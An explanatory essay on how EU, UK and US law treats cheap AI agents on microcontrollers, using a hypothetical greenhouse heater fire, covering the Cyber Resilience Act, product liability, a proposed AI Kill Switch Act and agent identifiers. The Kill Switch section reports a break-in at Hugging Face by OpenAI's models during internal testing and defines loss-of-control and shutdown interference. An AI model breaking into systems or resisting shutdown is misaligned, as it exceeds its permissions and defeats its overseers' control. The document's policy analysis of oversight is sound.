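The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", which includes almost any hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. It is in force, but its main duties begin on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer must then fix vulnerabilities for as long as people are likely to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years.

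Manufacturers must also tell buyers, at the time of purchase, the month and year support ends. That would solve most of the problem FTC staff had when they searched for such dates. A manufacturer that closes must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers. Embodied gave Moxie's owners roughly this kind of warning. The act does not require a closing company to keep its servers running or release its software.

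If a manufacturer pays one engineer $100,000 a year to support a $5 board for five years, the support costs $5 a board across 100,000 boards, but five cents across ten million. The five-year support requirement therefore favours large manufacturers and gives small ones a reason to sell fewer models for longer.

The closest the act comes to requiring a log of an agent's actions is its rule that products record "relevant internal activity", including changes to data, services or functions. That could include switching on a heater. But the rule is about security, and each manufacturer uses its own risk assessment to determine how it applies, so a company might record every login but no heater commands. Users must also be able to turn the recording off.

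Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A manufacturer must send an early warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell the affected users.

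The act's reporting duty covers products sold before December 2027, but its duty to fix vulnerabilities applies to those products only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The maker of a 2025 camera may therefore have to report a vulnerability that the act does not require it to fix.

An agent can also do harm without any attacker. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents whatever the cause, but only those that weaken the product's protection of its data or functions. If a model misjudges the temperature and overheats a shed, the manufacturer would probably have nothing to report because the product's security is intact. The required reports could therefore leave a regulator unaware that the agents in greenhouse controllers make bad decisions.

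Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main duties, and can also order a recall. For ten years, businesses must be able to name their suppliers and, where they have the information, the businesses they supplied, but they need not keep a list of consumers. A recall of 100,000 boards would therefore reach shops more reliably than the consumers who bought them.

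### Free software and outside models

The Cyber Resilience Act applies only to products that someone supplies in the course of a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes agent firmware and earns nothing from it has no duties under the act, and neither does a programmer who contributes code to someone else's free project. Posting software on a site such as GitHub doesn't change this.

Volunteers can also accept donations without coming under the act if they aren't seeking a profit. *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, gives paid technical support as one example of what can bring free software within the act, if the fee exceeds the actual cost.

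The act has a category between volunteers and manufacturers for "stewards", organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. OpenClaw's foundation may be one. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps to develop, but it cannot be fined under the act. A steward must be a legal person, such as a company or foundation, so a volunteer working alone cannot be one.

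A company that loads a volunteer's firmware onto boards and sells them under its own name becomes the manufacturer of the whole product. It must check the free code before using it, fix vulnerabilities in it and share the fixes with whoever maintains it. This division of work is sensible because the company has income from the boards and the volunteer has none. Making volunteers liable would mostly persuade them to stop publishing. But the current division leaves nobody responsible for the firmware when an owner downloads it directly.

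The greenhouse owner does not become a manufacturer either. Someone who substantially modifies a product takes on a manufacturer's duties only if they supply the modified version to the market. Adding a heater tool to MimiClaw for one's own shed does not meet that condition, and neither does giving WireClaw a new rule by chat.

ESP-Claw is a harder case because Espressif gives the firmware away and sells the chips that run it. Whether that is a commercial activity depends on how the company makes money from the software. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced non-binding advice on free software and remote services, with 67 practical examples. It also confirmed the September 2026 and December 2027 dates.

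The act often does not cover the model itself. Remote processing counts as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed the software or is responsible for its design, and the product needs the processing to perform one of its functions. FoloToy's own cloud system would probably qualify, but a general-purpose model that the greenhouse owner rents from a separate company would not, even though it makes every decision about the heater.

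### Britain and the United States

Britain's product security regime has been in force since 29 April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. It bans passwords that are easy to guess or the same on every unit, the weakness that Mirai exploited. Manufacturers of consumer devices must also publish a contact for reporting vulnerabilities and the minimum period during which they will supply security updates. The law doesn't say how long that period must be, so a company can comply by promising a very short one. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

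The United States has no comparable federal law for consumer devices. In March 2024, the Federal Communications Commission approved a voluntary security label, the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, but UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the programme, withdrew in December 2025. California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since January 2020, and Oregon has a similar law. Only government lawyers, such as the state attorney general, can enforce California's law, so a person harmed by an insecure device could not sue under it.

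### Liability for defective products

A fine goes to the state, so it doesn't compensate the person whose house burned. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets a person claim compensation from a manufacturer for harm caused by a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products that enter the market or service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

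Each EU country must write the directive into its own law. Germany's new rules start on 9 December and cover apps and AI systems, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. A board that the greenhouse owner bought in the spring of 2026 remains under rules from 1985, which left unclear whether software was a product.

Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A model provider can therefore be sued under the directive even if the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover it. Free software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is again exempt. If a company builds that software into a product, the company, rather than the volunteer who wrote it, is liable for the software's defects.

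According to the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer could also be liable for harm caused by a lack of security updates. A product remains within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. The Act works well with liability law, since the Act sets the duty to supply updates and liability law gives an injured person a reason to ask whether they arrived.

The most useful provision for cheap agents is that a product may be defective if it relies on the internet and becomes unsafe when the connection fails. A controller that leaves a heater on after losing contact with its model closely fits that description. Companies that sell such controllers now have a financial reason to add a time limit like the one in Animus, and adding it costs almost nothing.

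The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. An owner whose agent heats an empty shed through July can't use it to claim the electricity bill. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for AI agents in general: a company that sells one under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The directive also excludes property used only for work, so a commercial nursery couldn't claim for dead seedlings as a hobbyist could.

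### A fire in the greenhouse

Suppose a fire happens in an EU country in February 2028, a month after the owner bought the parts. At two in the morning, the thermometer shows 4 degrees and the model turns the heater on. The owner's prepaid balance then runs out, and the provider refuses every later request. The firmware has no time limit, so the heater runs until the afternoon, when it sets fire to a stack of plastic pots. The fire destroys the greenhouse and damages the neighbour's house.

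The neighbour would most likely claim from the owner, who chose the heater, installed the agent and left it unattended. National law governs that claim, and in many countries the neighbour would have to prove that the owner was careless. In 2022, the European Commission proposed rules to make such claims easier to prove when AI was involved, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The owner's home insurance might pay if the policy covers a homemade controller.

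The most obvious fault is that the volunteer omitted a time limit. The directive exempts the volunteer, and a negligence claim would be hard to win against a stranger who gave away code without knowing it would control a heater. The volunteer may also be anonymous, live on another continent or have no money.

The chip maker has a strong defence, because the chip held its pin at the voltage the firmware set. A company also does not become responsible for outside software merely by making it possible to install or by recommending certain brands. If the chip had failed, its maker and whoever imported the board into the EU from a foreign manufacturer would both be liable. A shop is usually liable only if nobody can identify the manufacturer and the shop does not name its own supplier within a month of a request.

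The provider's model sensibly turned the heater on at 4 degrees, and the provider stopped service when the customer ran out of credit. The neighbour could argue that a safe service would have sent one last command to turn the heater off, but the provider had no way to contact the board. The claim would be stronger if the model had turned the heater on when the thermometer showed 25 degrees. Even then, a court would have to decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect from a general-purpose model when a stranger connects it to a heater.

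To tell these versions of events apart, the neighbour would need a different record from each party:

| Party | Record a claimant would need | How the record could be missing or useless |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The board's batch number and the maker's test results | The fire destroyed the board |
| Volunteer | The exact version of the firmware | The repository keeps old versions, but nobody knows which one the owner installed or altered |
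| Seller | The receipt and the product page from the day of sale | The seller has since rewritten the page |
| Model provider | The last requests and replies, and the time of the first refusal | The provider has deleted its logs |
| Operator | The instruction, settings, stored rules and wiring | The only copy was on the board, and the owner has a reason not to help |

The provider's record is the most urgent to preserve. If the provider keeps its logs for only a month, a lawyer who writes in April about a February fire will probably be too late. Within days of the fire, the neighbour should ask the provider to preserve the logs, but may not know which provider the owner used, or even that the shed contained an agent.

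Under the directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This could help when the product uses a language model, because the model may answer differently when an investigator repeats a question. But these rules apply only to claims under the directive, so they would not help the neighbour obtain evidence from the volunteer. A disclosure order also would not help if nobody had kept logs.

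If a company bought the same boards, loaded the same firmware and sold them as greenhouse controllers, it would be the manufacturer of the whole product, including the volunteer's code. The model service would also count as a component if the company had built it into the controller. The neighbour would have one defendant, and would have to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage and that the defect caused it. The fact that the heater stayed on after the model stopped responding would be good evidence of a defect.

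If a company had sold the finished controller, the neighbour would have a much better chance of compensation for a fire caused by the same board. This gives cautious companies a reason to sell bare boards and let customers download the agent themselves. A court might still hold a company responsible if the seller presented the download as part of the product, but would find this harder if the seller's website only mentioned that other people had used the board to run an agent.

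### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

None of these laws lets a regulator make a model provider stop a dangerous agent. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create that power, though for much larger emergencies than a greenhouse fire. This account uses the text posted by the bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, which is dated ten days before the bill was introduced.

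The bill would cover a company only if it met several conditions. Developing its AI system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must operate the system, or a larger one that incorporates it, and offer the technology to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A company that offers the system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

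Companies that meet the test would have to be able to do the following:

- stop inference, which means stop the model from producing answers
- end users' access
- suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern"
- shut the system down

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days and would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model down or moving an operation to a backup.

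The department could not order a company to act until a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. At $20,000 per greenhouse fire, it would take 5,000 fires to reach that sum. Other kinds have no minimum harm, including interference with a lawful shutdown and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, that definition might include quite small events, though the department would have to keep its order proportionate.

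A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, over 14 times the roughly $1.4 million a day that a company just meeting the revenue test would earn from the technology. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

The bill does not mention microcontrollers, and it would reach a remote-model agent only through the company that runs its model:

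| Where the agent gets its model | Would an order reach it? | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| A large provider that meets the test | Yes | The heater in its last setting; stored rules |
| A broker that resells a large provider's model | Yes, through the provider | The agent itself, if the broker offers another model |
| A small company that hosts a model | No, if the company earns less than $500 million from it | The agent |
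| A computer in the owner's home | Almost certainly not | The agent |
| The board itself | Almost certainly not | The agent |

The bill would miss most local-model agents. Models small enough for a home computer probably cost far less than $100 million to develop, and a person who runs one at home is not selling access to it. Rep. Ted Lieu argued for the bill by pointing to "advanced closed-weight models", which people cannot download, in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), an August interview published by his office. The department could update the definitions each year and would have to consider how companies release their models. But even a broader definition would not let a developer stop a copy already running in someone's house.

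The power to suspend a "use pattern" could matter most for cheap agents. MimiClaw's requests open with a standard sentence, which a provider could use to block every MimiClaw board at once. That would help if someone had hijacked thousands of them, but on a January night it would also stop the agents keeping greenhouses warm. The bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but a private greenhouse does not qualify. The provider would have to notify users where practicable.

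The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill partly as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The bill might not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill concerns systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing.

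Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. At the end of November, it was still before the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise it will lapse, and someone will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Lieu's election in November to the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats may improve its chances then, because the party will control the House.

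### Identifiers and registration

A provider might block all MimiClaw boards because it can't tell them apart. An identifier for each agent would allow a narrower block. Chan and colleagues suggested such identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* and develop the idea in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). The 2025 paper proposes linking agents to the people or companies legally responsible for them, certifying facts about how agents behave, and setting up channels for reporting incidents. It compares these shared systems to HTTPS, which lets a browser check which website it has reached.

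For the greenhouse, the simplest version would be a separate number for each board, which the firmware would include in every request to the model and the provider would link to the owner's account. If an owner ran ten boards on one access key, the provider could then cut off the faulty pump without cutting off the heater, and the neighbour's lawyer could ask for the records of one board. Registration would go further by requiring owners to list their names and boards in a register that an authority could search.

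Privacy is a serious objection. A list of homes with agents would interest burglars, particularly if it showed which agents controlled door locks. Records of when a heater runs also suggest when people are at home. Chan and colleagues themselves discuss the risk that greater visibility could harm privacy and concentrate power. One reply is that the number could work like a car's number plate, which doesn't reveal the owner's name. The provider would hold the owner's details and release them only when a court asks. This would protect owners from their neighbours, but not from a leak at the provider, and Miko's exposed dataset shows that such leaks happen.

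The cost depends on how much checking the system requires. Adding a number to a message costs almost nothing, and providers already keep accounts. Verifying each owner's identity would cost more, perhaps as much as the dollar of profit on a board. PIRG's researchers found it easy to sign up with most providers, so a strict check would be a large change. A provider could verify each account once instead of each board and reserve the strictest checks for companies that put one key into thousands of products.

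People who intend to cause harm are the least likely to cooperate. They could give false details or copy another board's number. Attestation would make copying harder, but most cheap boards don't offer it. A model provider could refuse any agent without a valid identifier, but people could avoid that check by running a model locally.

Evasion matters less for forgotten boards, which are the more common problem. Their owners were not trying to hide when they opened an account, and most would probably have accepted a number and given a working email address. A provider could ask them once a year to confirm that address and say what the board controls. This would be cheap and need no public register, and the provider would learn whether cutting off a particular board might leave a heater on.

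The case for compulsory registration is weaker. It would burden even hobbyists who run an agent in a reading lamp, and the authority would spend much of its time on owners who had moved or thrown the board away. If an owner runs a local model in a shed, a label by the shed's power switch with a name, a telephone number and the firmware version would probably be more useful to the fire brigade than an entry in a national database.
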